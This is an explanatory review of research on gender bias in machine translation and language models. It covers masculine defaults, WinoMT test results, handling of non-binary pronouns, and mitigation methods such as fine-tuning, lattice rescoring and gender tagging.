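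Showing two versions also requires a person to read them. A program that translates subtitles or product reviews usually needs a single translation, and the help page says the feature doesn't work with every Google Translate option. Researchers often test Google Translate through such programs. *Identifying Gender Stereotypes and Biases in Automated Translation from English to Italian* (2025) found that, of 157 gender-neutral English words, Google Translate gave 91 a masculine Italian form and 32 a feminine one. Google's website had offered both forms for single words in Italian since 2018. Results like this may describe what other software receives from Google rather than what visitors to the website see.

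The fix may also fail on the website. In February 2025, almost five years after Google extended it to Finnish, Savoldi and colleagues tested a pair of Finnish sentences, and the doctor came out as "he" and the nurse as "she". Using a pair of sentences may have mattered, but the example is too small to show why Google Translate gave no second translation.

In *Get more context and understand translations more deeply with new AI-powered updates*, Sheets (2026) announced that the Translate app in the United States and India would also use Google's Gemini model to suggest alternative wordings and explain when to use them. The announcement covers idioms and tone but doesn't mention gender.

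### Tests from 2025 and 2026

Later tests still find the masculine default in Google Translate and in language models. *Translate With Care* (Zahraei and Emami, 2025) tested translations into English from Persian, Indonesian, Finnish, Turkish, Estonian and Azerbaijani. Many of the sentences mentioned a man and a woman and then used a neutral pronoun that could refer to either. When the context was leadership or professional success, Google Translate and a 2023 version of GPT-4 chose male pronouns four to six times as often as female ones.

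The same study reports accuracy close to zero on sentences that called for a neutral translation. This figure deserves less weight because the researchers' preferred translations used "one", as in "My daughter and son are working, and one is happy", which few human translators would write. The researchers chose "one" over "they" partly because "they" can be plural.

A Basque test called WinoMTeus covers more systems. In *Gender Bias in MT for a Genderless Language*, Murillo, Perez-de-Viñaspre and Perez (2026) adapted an English test set about occupations into 1,827 Basque sentences, none of which indicates the workers' gender. They translated the sentences into Spanish with 15 systems, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Google Translate, and into French with 14 of them. They then compared each occupation's gender in the translations with July 2025 figures from the Basque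 public employment service. Using Basque figures removes one weakness of the 2018 study, which compared Basque sentences with American workers.

All 15 systems favoured masculine forms. The translations reflected the gender makeup of the local workforce to some extent. For Spanish, the correlation between women's share of a job and the share of feminine translations was 0.49 for GPT-5, 0.39 for Google Translate and 0.19 for Claude Sonnet 4. But the systems still used masculine forms for many jobs held mostly by women in the Basque Country.

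Murillo and colleagues measure this gap with a score that compares the share of masculine translations with the share of men in the job. A score of 0 means that the two shares are equal, and 1 means that the masculine share is twice the share of men. In Spanish, "housekeeper" scored 23.4 on average across the systems. Only 3.5% of Basque housekeepers are men, so masculine forms must have made up roughly 85% of the translations. "Tailor" scored 12.4, even though about 98% of its translations were masculine, because 7.3% of tailors are men. The score is therefore a poor guide to which job a system translates worst, but for both jobs the share of masculine translations is far higher than the share of men.

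The opposite error was rare. "Nurse" was the only job that several systems consistently translated with mostly feminine forms, and the share of feminine translations exceeded the real share of women by just 18% in Spanish and 16% in French. The few larger feminine scores came mostly from mistranslations. For example, one system often turned "ertzain", a Basque police officer, into "la Ertzaintza", the police force, whose name is a feminine noun.

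Spanish and French conventionally use the masculine for someone whose sex is unknown, so "el recepcionista" may reflect ordinary grammar rather than an assumption about receptionists. This makes a masculine default less surprising in Spanish than in English, which has "they". But the convention doesn't explain why nurses are an exception, since a system that only followed it would make them masculine too.

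The test also has a setting that encourages amplification. For several of the models, the researchers set the temperature, which controls randomness, to zero, so the model always picks the most likely next word. They acknowledge that people usually run these models with more randomness. A model with a 70% preference for the masculine would then produce some feminine translations, which would not appear in the test.

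Hackenbuchner, Gkovedarou and Daems (2025), in *GENDEROUS*, took a different approach and checked every translation by hand. They chose 30 occupations from American statistics: ten dominated by women, ten dominated by men and ten fairly mixed. Each appears in a plain sentence, such as "The assistant finished the work", and in 15 more with adjectives such as "clever". In February and March 2025, the researchers translated these into Greek, German, Spanish and Dutch with four systems. Averaged over Greek, German and Spanish, the share of masculine translations was:

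| System | Masculine translations |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 76.7% |
| Google Translate | 71.3% |
| DeepL | 70.3% |
| EuroLLM 9B | 65.7% |

EuroLLM, a small open model, seems to do best, but partly because it made more errors, which the researchers counted separately. The language models did no better than the dedicated translation systems, which produced more feminine forms overall.

The results by occupation show a masculine default that is distinct from stereotypes about jobs. In these three languages, male-dominated and mixed occupations both came out masculine about 90% of the time. If the systems had reflected the gender makeup of the workforce, the rate for mixed occupations would have been somewhere in the middle. Feminine forms appeared almost only in female-dominated occupations, where describing the worker as "shy" or "pleasant" made a masculine translation less likely. The systems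 apparently default to the masculine unless a job is strongly associated with women.

Dutch was an exception, with 60% to 75% neutral translations depending on the system. Most Dutch job titles have no separate feminine form in common use, so the translations rarely had to specify a gender. The same program can therefore be heavily skewed in Spanish and much less so in Dutch, and a bias score for a translation system means little unless the target language is given.

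The newest results, from November 2026, are in *From Gender Priors to Contextual Disambiguation in MT* (Manna, Mohebbi and colleagues, 2026). The study used three open language models, each trained further for translation, to translate English sentences in which "they" replaced "he" or "she" into Italian, Spanish, French and German. Between 69% and 93% of the gendered translations were masculine. TowerPlus had the strongest masculine default, although it was also the best of the three at using the right form when a sentence stated the gender. Its masculine share was higher than that of the general model it came from, for example 93% against 87% in Spanish, so getting better at translation evidently does not remove the default. However, these are fairly small models, and neither this study nor the Basque one covers the leading models of late 2026.

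### Pronouns other than "he" and "she"

Offering a feminine and a masculine translation leaves out people who use neither "he" nor "she". Google said in 2018 that it was thinking about non-binary gender, but its help page still lists only the two forms.

Lauscher, Nozza and colleagues (2023), in *What about em?*, were the first to test a wide range of pronouns in commercial translation. They used simple sentences with eight sets of English pronouns, including "they", newer pronouns such as "xe" and "ey", and emoji. Google Translate, Bing and DeepL translated the sentences into Danish, French, German and Italian, and Google Translate and Bing also translated them into Farsi. Native speakers judged the results.

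The word "they" sometimes disrupted the whole translated sentence, and only half of the Italian translations were grammatical. The systems often copied newer pronouns unchanged, which avoids misgendering anyone but could produce nonsense. One of the systems (DeepL, Bing or Google) turned "Olivia found eir ring" into German about an "Eir-Ring", as if this were a type of ring. When a system did translate "xe" or "ey", it produced a gendered pronoun 56% of the time. From Danish to English, the gender-neutral pronoun "hen" became "he" in about 72% of cases. None of the systems translated it as "they", the obvious equivalent.

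The researchers also asked people affected by the problem what they would prefer, and found no consensus. The most popular choice was a matching pronoun in the other language, but many languages have no established one. Several German speakers avoided the pronoun. One translated "Liam received a good grade, so they were happy" as the equivalent of "Liam received a good grade and was therefore happy". Lauscher and colleagues recommended letting users choose where possible, and otherwise avoiding gendered pronouns.

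These results are now historical, but GENDEROUS includes a more recent test. Its remaining 30 sentences add "their", as in "The assistant finished their work". Hackenbuchner and colleagues expected neutral translations but almost never got them in Greek, German or Spanish. In Dutch, DeepL had mostly translated the plain sentences neutrally, but it made 70% of the sentences with "their" masculine, often by turning "their work" into "his work". GPT-4o translated 70% of them neutrally. Google Translate and DeepL also sometimes treated "their" as plural and translated one firefighter as several.

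Not all of these translations are clearly wrong. "Their" is also the ordinary English pronoun for someone whose gender is unknown, and the researchers accepted both masculine and feminine translations of the same sentences without "their". But a reader who knows that the assistant uses "they" would have no way to convey that.

*GRUFF* (2026) tested how language models continue German text, without any translation. After a gender-neutral noun, the models almost never chose a new pronoun such as "xier", but they could use one correctly when the text had already introduced it. A translation system that let users state a person's pronouns might therefore be able to use them correctly, at least in languages where such pronouns exist.

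## Translation errors when the sentence does give a gender

Some sentences, unlike "o bir doktor", indicate whether a person is a man or a woman. In "The doctor asked the nurse to help her in the procedure", the doctor is a woman, so a translation that makes her a man is wrong. In this section, bias means a pattern in such errors. Systems mistranslate the gender of women more often than that of men, and they make more errors for both sexes when the job is stereotypically associated with the opposite sex.

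"Her" cannot refer to the nurse, because the nurse is the one helping and the pronoun would then be "herself". It could refer to somebody outside the sentence, but most readers would take it to mean the doctor. A correct Spanish translation is "La doctora le pidió a la enfermera que le ayudara con el procedimiento". The typical mistake is to begin with "El doctor" and leave the rest unchanged. A Spanish reader could not spot the mistake, because "le" is the same for men and women, and "la doctora" is the only sign of the doctor's sex. The nurse's sex is unknown, so either "la enfermera" or "el enfermero" is acceptable.

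To produce "la doctora", a system has to link a pronoun late in the sentence to a noun at the start, and give that pronoun more weight than all the examples of male doctors in the training data.

### The WinoMT test

Stanovsky, Smith and Zettlemoyer (2019), in *Evaluating Gender Bias in Machine Translation*, built the first large test of this problem. They combined Winogender and WinoBias, two collections of English sentences that other researchers had written to test whether programs can work out whom a pronoun refers to. People agree on the answer about 95% of the time. The combined set, called WinoMT, has 3,888 sentences, each with people described by their roles and a pronoun for one of them. Apart from 240 neutral sentences, the pronouns are split almost evenly between male and female. Stereotyped roles, such as a female nurse, are as common as counter-stereotyped ones, such as a female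 doctor. Murillo and colleagues later adapted WinoMT into Basque.

Scoring needs no human translations. After a system translates the sentences, one program finds the Spanish word that corresponds to "doctor", and another works out its gender from the article or ending. To check the programs' results, native speakers marked the gender in 100 translations for each system and language. They agreed with the programs 87% of the time on average, and with each other 90% of the time.

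Stanovsky and colleagues tested Google Translate, Microsoft Translator, Amazon Translate and SYSTRAN on eight languages, except that Amazon did not offer Ukrainian. They also tested two academic systems, one for French and one for German. They calculated three figures for each:

- Accuracy is the percentage of translations that give the person the right gender.
- The gender gap is the score for men minus the score for women.
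- The stereotype gap is the score for stereotyped roles minus the score for counter-stereotyped ones.

Both gaps are differences in F1 score. For women, F1 combines the share of women who get feminine forms with the share of feminine forms that refer to women. Suppose a system translates sentences about 100 women and 100 men, using feminine forms for 30 of the women and 10 of the men, and masculine forms for everyone else. Its accuracy is 60%, because it gets 30 women and 90 men right. It gets 30% of the women right, and 30 of its 40 feminine forms (75%) are correct, so its F1 for women is 2 × 0.30 × 0.75 ÷ (0.30 + 0.75), or 43%. The same calculation for men gives 69%, so the gender gap is 26 points.

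The 2019 results for Google Translate were:

| Target language | Accuracy | Gender gap (points) | Stereotype gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| French | 63.6% | 6.4 | 26.7 |
| German | 59.4% | 12.5 | 12.5 |
| Hebrew | 53.7% | 7.9 | 37.8 |
| Spanish | 53.1% | 23.4 | 21.3 |
| Arabic | 48.5% | 43.7 | 16.1 |
| Italian | 39.6% | 32.9 | 21.5 |
| Ukrainian | 38.4% | 43.6 | 10.8 |
| Russian | 37.7% | 36.8 | 11.4 |

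A system that translated every person as male would get about 47% right. Google Translate scored lower than that in Italian, Ukrainian and Russian, which is possible because a translation counts as wrong when the scoring program can't detect a gender in it. The other commercial systems ranged from 28.9% (SYSTRAN in Ukrainian) to 74.1% (Microsoft in German), and the academic systems scored about 50%.

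The two gaps measure different failings. Microsoft's German translations had no gender gap but a stereotype gap of 30 points, so the system handled men and women equally well overall but did much worse when either had a job stereotypically associated with the other gender. SYSTRAN's Arabic translations had a gender gap of 49 points and a stereotype gap of only 5. The small stereotype gap doesn't show that SYSTRAN did well, because a system that translated everyone as male would have no stereotype gap.

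### "The pretty doctor"

Stanovsky and colleagues also made a version of WinoMT with "handsome" before each man's role and "pretty" before each woman's, as in "the pretty doctor". Google Translate's accuracy rose from 53.1% to 63.5% in Spanish, from 37.7% to 48.9% in Russian and from 38.4% to 42.9% in Ukrainian.

One of their examples is about a janitor who dislikes a baker because "she" makes a mess of the kitchen. Google Translate made the baker a man, "el panadero", but correctly translated "she" as "ella", so the pronoun had no woman in the Spanish sentence to refer to. When the English sentence called the baker "pretty", Google Translate used the feminine "la panadera bonita".

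The adjective gave no new information about the baker's gender, which "she" had already established. Its effect shows that the system could produce the feminine word for a baker but had failed to connect the pronoun to the baker. A stereotypically feminine adjective right beside the noun influenced the translation more than the pronoun did. Adding adjectives is no use as a remedy, because whoever adds them must already know which person each pronoun refers to.

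### Ignoring the pronoun or assuming a man

Accuracy alone does not show whether a system used the pronoun to choose the gender. A system that makes every librarian a woman will be correct whenever the librarian is "she". *Are We Paying Attention to Her?* (2025) therefore tested systems on pairs of sentences that differ only in the pronoun. In one pair, an analyst consults a librarian because "she", or "he", knows a lot about books. A system passes only if it produces both "la bibliotecaria" and "il bibliotecario". Its minimal pair accuracy is the percentage of pairs it passes. A system that always ignored the pronoun would score zero, although half its translations could be right. A system that chose each gender by coin toss would pass a quarter of the pairs.

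In *Gender Disambiguation in Machine Translation*, the same research group (Manna, Mohebbi and colleagues, 2026) added a measure of what a system does when no pronoun indicates gender. They replaced "he" and "she" with "they" throughout WinoMT and adjusted the verbs to match. Prior bias is the split between masculine and feminine forms in the translations of these sentences, excluding translations in which the program detects no gender.

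The two measures distinguish a default from a failure to use context. A system that makes the mechanic a man for "they", "he" and "she" alike has a masculine default and also fails to use the pronoun. A system that makes the mechanic a man for "they" and "he" but a woman for "she" has an equally strong default, but it makes no errors when the sentence gives the gender. A system that picked genders at random would have no default and would still fail most pairs.

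Manna and colleagues compared three language models on English-to-Italian translation. The models have the same design and 7 billion parameters each (the numbers that training adjusts). Llama 2 is a general-purpose model from Meta. TowerBase is Llama 2 with further training on text in several languages, including translated sentences. TowerInstruct is TowerBase after instruction tuning (training on examples of translation requests and good responses). For comparison, the researchers took the 2025 results for three older dedicated translation systems, in which one part of the network processes the English and another generates the Italian.

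| System | Accuracy for men | Accuracy for women | Pairs passed | Masculine with "they" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPUS-MT (dedicated) | 70.1% | 20.6% | 6.1% | not measured |
| NLLB-200 (dedicated) | 79.6% | 41.8% | 30.2% | not measured |
| mBART (dedicated) | 83.2% | 46.5% | 38.5% | not measured |
| Llama 2 | 80.8% | 23.3% | 13.1% | 85.3% |
| TowerBase | 78.4% | 22.6% | 12.3% | 85.6% |
| TowerInstruct | 72.9% | 52.0% | 36.7% | 75.2% |

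The larger language models did not generally beat the older systems. mBART, an older system, had the highest overall accuracy, at 60.9% compared with 58.6% for TowerInstruct, and passed slightly more pairs. Llama 2 and TowerBase passed fewer pairs than random guessing would, because they so often defaulted to the same gender in both sentences.

Instruction tuning made a large difference. TowerInstruct passed three times as many pairs as TowerBase, and its masculine default fell by about ten percentage points. For women in counter-stereotyped jobs, accuracy rose from 8.4% to 40.9%. The earlier stage of training, which produced TowerBase, had not helped with gender, although it is known to improve translation in general.

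The gain was partly a redistribution, since accuracy for men fell by 5.5 points. But a shift towards feminine forms alone would not have tripled the number of pairs passed, because each pair also contains a man. About three-quarters of the pairs that Llama 2 and TowerBase passed involved jobs associated with women. These models seldom translated jobs associated with men in both genders, and never translated "mechanic" as "la meccanica". After instruction tuning, the pairs passed were split almost exactly evenly between jobs associated with women and jobs associated with men.

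The scoring program found no gender in 12.8% of TowerInstruct's translations and 9.4% of Llama 2's, and counted these as errors. Manna and colleagues report that their conclusions would hold even if all these translations were correct.

### The default can survive

Later results support the improvement in using context more consistently than the fall in the masculine default. In the November 2026 follow-up by Manna and colleagues, every model tuned for translation passed far more pairs than the general model it came from. TowerPlus gained the most, passing 64.3% of pairs in Italian and 87.0% in Spanish, compared with 10.2% and 20.4% for Google's Gemma 2, the model it is built on. As noted earlier, though, TowerPlus's masculine default grew stronger. GemmaX2, another translation model built on Gemma 2, passed 43.2% of the Italian pairs, and its default weakened from 85.7% masculine to 78.1%,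 so the March result for the default depends on the model.

Staliūnaitė, Cheng and Vlachos (2025) reached a compatible result by a different method in *Uncertainty Quantification for Evaluating Machine Translation Bias*. They argued that a model should be confident when the sentence makes the gender clear and uncertain when it doesn't. Models that were accurate on clear sentences did not necessarily show the right uncertainty on ambiguous ones, and attempts to remove bias affected the two kinds of sentence independently. A good WinoMT score is therefore little evidence that a system will avoid favouring one gender when the sentence doesn't give the doctor's.

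Manna and colleagues also investigated how the models use the pronoun. Language models contain hundreds of components called attention heads, which pass information from earlier words to the word the model is generating. In their March study, attention to "she" increased most between Llama 2 and TowerBase, even though TowerBase's translations were no better. The pronoun apparently gained influence inside the model before it had much effect on the output. But the researchers couldn't tell from this correlation whether the heads affect the translations, so in November they switched some of them off.

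They ranked the heads by how much attention each gave to the pronoun while the model generated the job title, and disabled the highest-ranked ones. They then checked whether this changed the article before the job title, such as "il" or "la", in translations that had been correct. In TowerInstruct, disabling 4 of the 1,024 heads changed 74.3% of the feminine Italian articles to masculine, but only 9.5% of the masculine ones to feminine. In TowerPlus, disabling 7 of 672 heads changed 27.2% of the feminine articles and 0.6% of the masculine ones. Disabling heads at random had almost no effect.

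This is good evidence that the models need the pronoun to produce a feminine form and will mostly produce a masculine one without it. It also explains how TowerPlus can have a very strong masculine default and still make the best use of context, since "she" overrides the default without weakening it. But the method only finds heads that attend directly to the pronoun, so information about men could still reach the translation in some other way.

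### Commercial systems in 2025 and 2026

TowerInstruct and TowerPlus are small models that few members of the public use. In *Gender Bias Evaluation in English-Portuguese Automated Translation Outputs*, Xu and Mendes (2026) had four widely used systems translate 120 WinoMT sentences into European Portuguese and checked the results by hand. Half the sentences were about men and half about women, all in roles stereotypically associated with the other gender, so every translation that followed the stereotype was an error.

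| System | Job title has the right gender | Pronoun has the right gender | Pronoun's gender is lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Translate | 67.5% | 54.2% | 41.7% |
| DeepL | 58.3% | 54.2% | 42.5% |
| GPT-4o | 55.0% | 71.7% | 25.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 51.7% | 96.7% | 3.3% |

The two dedicated translation systems did better on job titles than the two language models, whose odds of being right were about half as high. Across all four systems, the odds of a correct job title were less than a fifth as high for women as for men. With 120 sentences, each percentage has a margin of error of about plus or minus nine points, so the order of the middle systems is not reliable.

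GPT-4o's errors differed from the other models'. It made 46.7% of job titles masculine, close to the correct half, but got the gender wrong in 45% of them. It followed job stereotypes in both directions, turning male secretaries into women about as often as it turned female mechanics into men. DeepSeek-V3, by contrast, made 75% of job titles masculine.

DeepSeek-V3 nearly always kept the pronoun's gender, but the totals imply that at least 54 of its 120 translations had the right pronoun and the wrong gender for the person it referred to. Portuguese often omits the subject pronoun, so "porque tinha fome" can mean "because he was hungry" or "because she was hungry". The dedicated systems lost the gender this way in about two-fifths of the sentences. Xu and Mendes treat keeping the pronoun's gender as a sign that a system has identified whom the pronoun refers to, but "she" can become "ela"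 through word-for-word translation.

Such a translation can change who did what. One of the sentences is "The mechanic gave the clerk a present because she won the lottery", in which "she" is supposed to refer to the mechanic. If the Portuguese translation makes the mechanic male and the clerk female, and translates "she" as "ela", the reader will conclude that the clerk won.

Mekky, El Herraoui and colleagues (2025), in *HALF*, ran 2,000 WinoMT sentences through eight language models and into seven of the original eight languages, leaving out Hebrew. They calculated the stereotype gap from accuracy instead of F1, so their figures are not directly comparable with those from 2019. Averaged over the seven languages, the gaps for six of the models were:

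| Model | Stereotype gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| o4-mini | 15 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 22 |
| GPT-4.1 | 25 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 28 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 34 |
| Llama 8B | 50 |

OpenAI's o4-mini, the only model tested that writes out intermediate steps before answering, had the smallest gap in every language except German. Such reasoning also reduced bias in some models on the word-association tests. It makes sense that it would help here, since working out whom "she" refers to is a small reasoning problem, but one model is not enough to show that reasoning was the cause. The gap also does not measure how many errors a model made. A gap of 15 points could mean 95% accuracy on stereotyped roles and 80% on the others, or 60% and 45%.

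All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, and none of the studies runs the full test on the leading models of late 2026. Manna and colleagues give one example from ChatGPT, dated 26 July 2026, in which a cook makes soup for a housekeeper because "he", or in the other version "she", helped to clean. ChatGPT translated the housekeeper as "la governante", a woman, both times, so the error had not disappeared by then. The example is awkward, though, because "il governante" normally means a ruler, and a translator would have to find another term for a male housekeeper.

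### What template sentences miss

Xu and Mendes point out that the pronoun in a WinoMT sentence could often refer grammatically to either person, and that readers rely on knowledge of the world to decide. In the lottery sentence, for example, a reader could reasonably think that the clerk had won and that the present was meant to congratulate her. A system that made the clerk a woman and the mechanic a man would then be marked wrong for a defensible translation. The 95% agreement among people suggests that this affects only a small part of the score.

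The test also sometimes requires a form that the target language lacks. Stanovsky and colleagues mention the Spanish "sastre" (tailor) and the French "soldat" (soldier), which have no feminine form. They warn that developers could easily tune a system to a test of this size. WinoMT has been public since 2019, so newer models may have been trained on its sentences.

A larger doubt is that errors on WinoMT may not predict errors in ordinary text, since few people write sentences with two job titles, no names and a single pronoun as the only clue. *Collecting a Large-Scale Gender Bias Dataset for Coreference Resolution and Machine Translation* (Levy, Lazar and Stanovsky, 2021) addressed this by using grammatical patterns to find 108,000 real English sentences that link a role to a pronoun. Models still tended to follow stereotypes when the pronoun contradicted them, so the problem is not limited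 to artificial sentences.

*MT-GenEval* (2022) also uses naturally occurring sentences, in versions that differ only in gender, to test translation from English into eight languages. In one part, the clue to gender is in a neighbouring sentence, so a system that translates one sentence at a time cannot use it. WinoMT cannot detect this weakness because each of its sentences stands alone.

The most detailed evidence on ordinary language comes from Rescigno, Vanmassenhove and Monti (2026), in *ConGA*. They used English sentences from TED talks, and a linguist marked every word that referred to a person as masculine, feminine or ambiguous. There were 1,559 such words, of which 356 were masculine, 294 feminine and 909 ambiguous. TowerInstruct and mBART translated the sentences into Italian, and the linguist marked the gender of the Italian words in the same way. A program then matched the people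 in the two versions:

| English to Italian | TowerInstruct | mBART |
|---|---|---|
| Feminine, kept feminine | 104 | 88 |
| Feminine, made masculine | 8 | 25 |
| Masculine, kept masculine | 173 | 165 |
| Masculine, made feminine | 0 | 2 |
| Ambiguous, made masculine | 215 | 221 |
| Ambiguous, made feminine | 35 | 29 |

When the English gave a woman's gender and the Italian translation showed a gender, TowerInstruct got it wrong 7% of the time and mBART 22%. On WinoMT, both were wrong about women roughly half the time. The comparison is not exact, because WinoMT counts translations with no detectable gender as errors, while the 7% and 22% figures exclude them. The difference is still large. A likely reason is that WinoMT deliberately includes many women in unexpected jobs, while speakers in ordinary talks often make a person's gender obvious.

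Rescigno and colleagues report a worse result, with TowerInstruct correctly reproducing only 35% of the feminine words. They count every "she" that Italian properly leaves out as a failure, so the percentage is a poor measure of how often the translation misleads anyone.

Some of the remaining errors did not involve jobs. In one sentence, women had to stop working once they got married because their husbands wouldn't let them. Both systems used the feminine "sposate" for "married" and then, a few words later, the masculine "li" for the same women.

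Errors were much rarer in these talks than masculine translations of people whose gender was unknown. TowerInstruct translated 8 women as men, while it gave a gender to 250 ambiguous references and made 215 of them (86%) masculine. The study covers one pair of languages and two fairly small models, and it relies on a single linguist's judgments. If the proportions are typical, a test that counts only errors will miss most of the masculine forms that a system adds to ordinary text.

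## Retraining, tagging and prompting translation systems

One way to reduce these errors would be to balance the training data so that women appear as often as men and in the same jobs. Saunders and Byrne (2020), in *Reducing Gender Bias in Neural Machine Translation as a Domain Adaptation Problem*, tried a rough version of this, but it helped little. They got much larger gains from 388 very simple sentences. In their experiment, bias means that the translation gets a person's gender wrong even though the English specifies it.

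### Why balancing the data is hard

Their English–German system was trained on 17.5 million sentence pairs. About 12% of the English sentences contained a gendered word such as "he" or "woman", and sentences with male words outnumbered those with female words by 2.4 to 1. Balancing that ratio would not have been enough. Their English–Spanish system was trained on United Nations documents, where the ratio was only 1.1 to 1, yet on the WinoMT test it still translated more than six people as male for every one it translated as female. Many of the female words in those documents appeared in phrases such as "empower women" and "violence against women", which are of little use for learning how to translate "engineer".

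So the training data has to be balanced between genders for each job. The usual method is to add a copy of every gendered sentence with the genders reversed. In English this mostly means swapping a short list of words. In German or Spanish, nouns, articles and adjectives change too, and a program has to change the gender of the same person in both the original sentence and its translation. Saunders and Byrne simplified this by reversing the genders in the English and having their original system translate the result.

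Further training the Hebrew system on gendered sentences with human translations reduced its gender gap on WinoMT from 15.1 points to 12.2. Using the system's own translations of the same sentences instead reintroduced the old bias and widened the gap to 23.0. Training on original and gender-reversed sentences together raised accuracy by about four points in German and three in Spanish, but lowered it by three in Hebrew.

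### What 388 sentences taught, and what the system forgot

The alternative was to leave the original data unchanged and train the finished system briefly on new examples, a procedure called fine-tuning. Saunders and Byrne wrote two sentences for each of 194 professions, such as "The engineer finished his work" and "The engineer finished her work". They translated the sentences by machine and checked the translations by hand. The extra training took minutes on one graphics processor, compared with several hours for the gender-swapped data.

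Training the system until it had more or less fully learned the new sentences raised its German accuracy on WinoMT from 60.1% to 85.3%. But its German translations of ordinary news text got worse. Their BLEU score, which measures from 0 to 100 how many words and short phrases a translation shares with a human one, fell from 42.7 to 36.5. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. All of the system's translations depend on the same set of numbers, so adjusting those numbers to fit 388 nearly identical sentences makes its other translations worse.

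Stopping the training early limits the damage, but also the gain. Saunders and Byrne tried two other remedies. The first, elastic weight consolidation, adds a penalty for changing numbers that matter to the system's earlier skills:

quantity to minimise = error on the new sentences + λ × sum of F × (new value − old value)²

F estimates how much the earlier translations depend on a given number, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Changing a number by 0.1 adds 0.1 × λ to the penalty if its F is 10, but only 0.001 × λ if its F is 0.1. Training therefore mostly changes numbers that have little effect on the earlier translations.

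The second remedy, lattice rescoring, uses both the original system and the fine-tuned one. The original system translates the sentence, giving "der Arzt" for "the doctor". A program then lists every version that differs only in gender, including "die Ärztin" and ungrammatical mixtures such as "die Arzt". The fine-tuned system selects the version to which it assigns the highest probability. Because it can change only gender, any general translation ability it lost during fine-tuning has little effect on the result.

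| Version of the system | German accuracy | German BLEU | Spanish accuracy | Spanish BLEU | Hebrew accuracy | Hebrew BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 60.1% | 42.7 | 49.6% | 27.8 | 51.3% | 23.8 |
| Original and gender-swapped sentences | 64.0% | 42.5 | 52.8% | 27.7 | 48.3% | 23.8 |
| 388 sentences, stopped early | 78.3% | 40.8 | 68.6% | 26.7 | 65.7% | 22.9 |
| 388 sentences, full training | 85.3% | 36.5 | 72.4% | 25.3 | 72.6% | 22.5 |
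| 388 sentences, with penalty | 74.2% | 42.2 | 67.8% | 27.2 | 65.2% | 23.3 |
| Rescoring with the fully trained system | 81.7% | 42.5 | 68.4% | 27.7 | 63.8% | 23.6 |

Rescoring kept more than 80% of the accuracy gain in German and Spanish, with almost no loss in BLEU. In Hebrew it kept 58%. The method can only change the gender of words the original system found, and the Hebrew system, which was trained on just 185,000 sentence pairs, was weak. Rescoring also works without access to the original system. It raised the accuracy of Google Translate's 2019 output from 59.4% to 80.0% in German and from 53.1% to 68.9% in Spanish.

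Some of the 194 professions also appear in WinoMT, so the system might simply have learned words like "Ärztin". To check, Saunders and Byrne made a second set of 388 sentences with none of WinoMT's professions. With early stopping, this set produced about 60% of the first set's gain in German, three-quarters in Spanish and a little over a third in Hebrew. New vocabulary evidently accounted for part of the gain in all three languages, and for most of it in Hebrew.

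The steady BLEU scores don't rule out new gender errors. A wrong gender often changes only a word or two in a sentence, so the score would barely change if a system had begun mistranslating some men as women.

### The other person in the sentence

This kind of training can raise a system's WinoMT score without teaching it whom a pronoun refers to. In "The developer argued with the designer because she did not like the design", the test checks only whether the translation makes the developer a woman. A system that has learned to use feminine forms for everyone whenever a sentence contains "she" will get full marks.

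*Neural Machine Translation Doesn't Translate Gender Coreference Right Unless You Make It* (Saunders, Sallis and Byrne, 2020) therefore also checked the second person in each test sentence, such as the designer. After fine-tuning on the 388 sentences, the share of second people given the pronoun's gender rose by 27.4 percentage points in German and 29.7 in Spanish. They were given it even more often than the people the pronouns referred to. A feminine designer is not strictly an error, because the sentence doesn't give the designer's gender, but the system had plainly not learned to work out who "she" was. Each of the 388 sentences contained only one person, so the system probably learned to apply the pronoun's gender to whoever came first, which is the wrong person in about two-thirds of the test sentences.

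This considerably weakens the earlier result. The accuracy figures are correct, but they overstate how well the system interpreted the sentences, and the earlier paper's evaluation could not have detected this.

### Telling the system the gender

A gender tag is a marker added to the input to indicate a person's gender, so that the system does not have to infer it. For example, "I am happy" is "je suis heureux" in French if a man says it and "je suis heureuse" if a woman does, but the English sentence does not show the speaker's gender. In *Getting Gender Right in Neural Machine Translation*, Vanmassenhove, Hardmeier and Way (2019) put the word "FEMALE" or "MALE" in front of every English sentence in a collection of European Parliament speeches to match the speaker's gender, and trained new systems on the result.

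The tags came from parliamentary records, which name each speaker, and a list of members with their predicted genders. Few text collections include such information. With the tags, French BLEU rose from 37.82 to 39.26. On first-person sentences, it rose by 1.25 points for female speakers and 0.66 for male speakers. In Spanish, where adjectives also depend on the speaker's gender, BLEU fell slightly. The French output also sometimes didn't match the tag, as when it used the masculine form of "embarrassed" for a woman.

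Vanmassenhove and colleagues found that the tag changed the system's choice of words as well as its grammar, and counted this as an improvement because the output came closer to the human translations. Men in the parliament used "crois" ("believe") relatively more than women did, while "pense" ("think"), which sounds less certain, was about equally common in both groups. The change in word choice could also be a new source of bias, because a woman who wanted her adjectives to agree with her gender might also get a more tentative speech.

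A single gender tag for a whole sentence doesn't work when two people in it differ in gender. Saunders and colleagues instead tagged individual words, marking "developer" as feminine and leaving "designer" unmarked. Their most promising training set had two people of different genders in each profession sentence, such as a feminine trainer and a masculine choreographer who "finished the work". These sentences left out the possessive pronoun, so only the tags indicated gender. In the table, "spread" is the change, in percentage points, in how often the second person took the first person's gender.

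| Fine-tuning and test | German accuracy | German spread | Spanish accuracy | Spanish spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 388 sentences, no tags | 82.3% | +27.4 | 66.3% | +29.7 |
| Two-person sentences, correct tags in the test | 77.4% | +1.1 | 80.6% | +0.3 |
| Two-person sentences, automatic tags in the test | 79.9% | +3.7 | 77.7% | +6.4 |
| Two-person sentences, no tags in the test | 57.5% | −5.8 | 47.9% | −2.5 |

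Tags nearly eliminated the spread, but the correct tags came from the test's answers. Without tags, the system did slightly worse than before any fine-tuning, so the method depends on someone supplying the correct ones.

The gender tags could come from a second program that works out whom each pronoun refers to. Saunders and colleagues used one whose answers matched people's on 84% of the sentences, and no less often for women or for unexpected jobs. When such a program wrongly links "she" to the designer instead of the developer, it tags the designer as a woman, and the translation system uses its default gender for the developer. Such errors probably explain why the spread in Spanish rose from 0.3 to 6.4 points with automatic tags. The approach also needs a pronoun, and each of these test sentences had exactly one.

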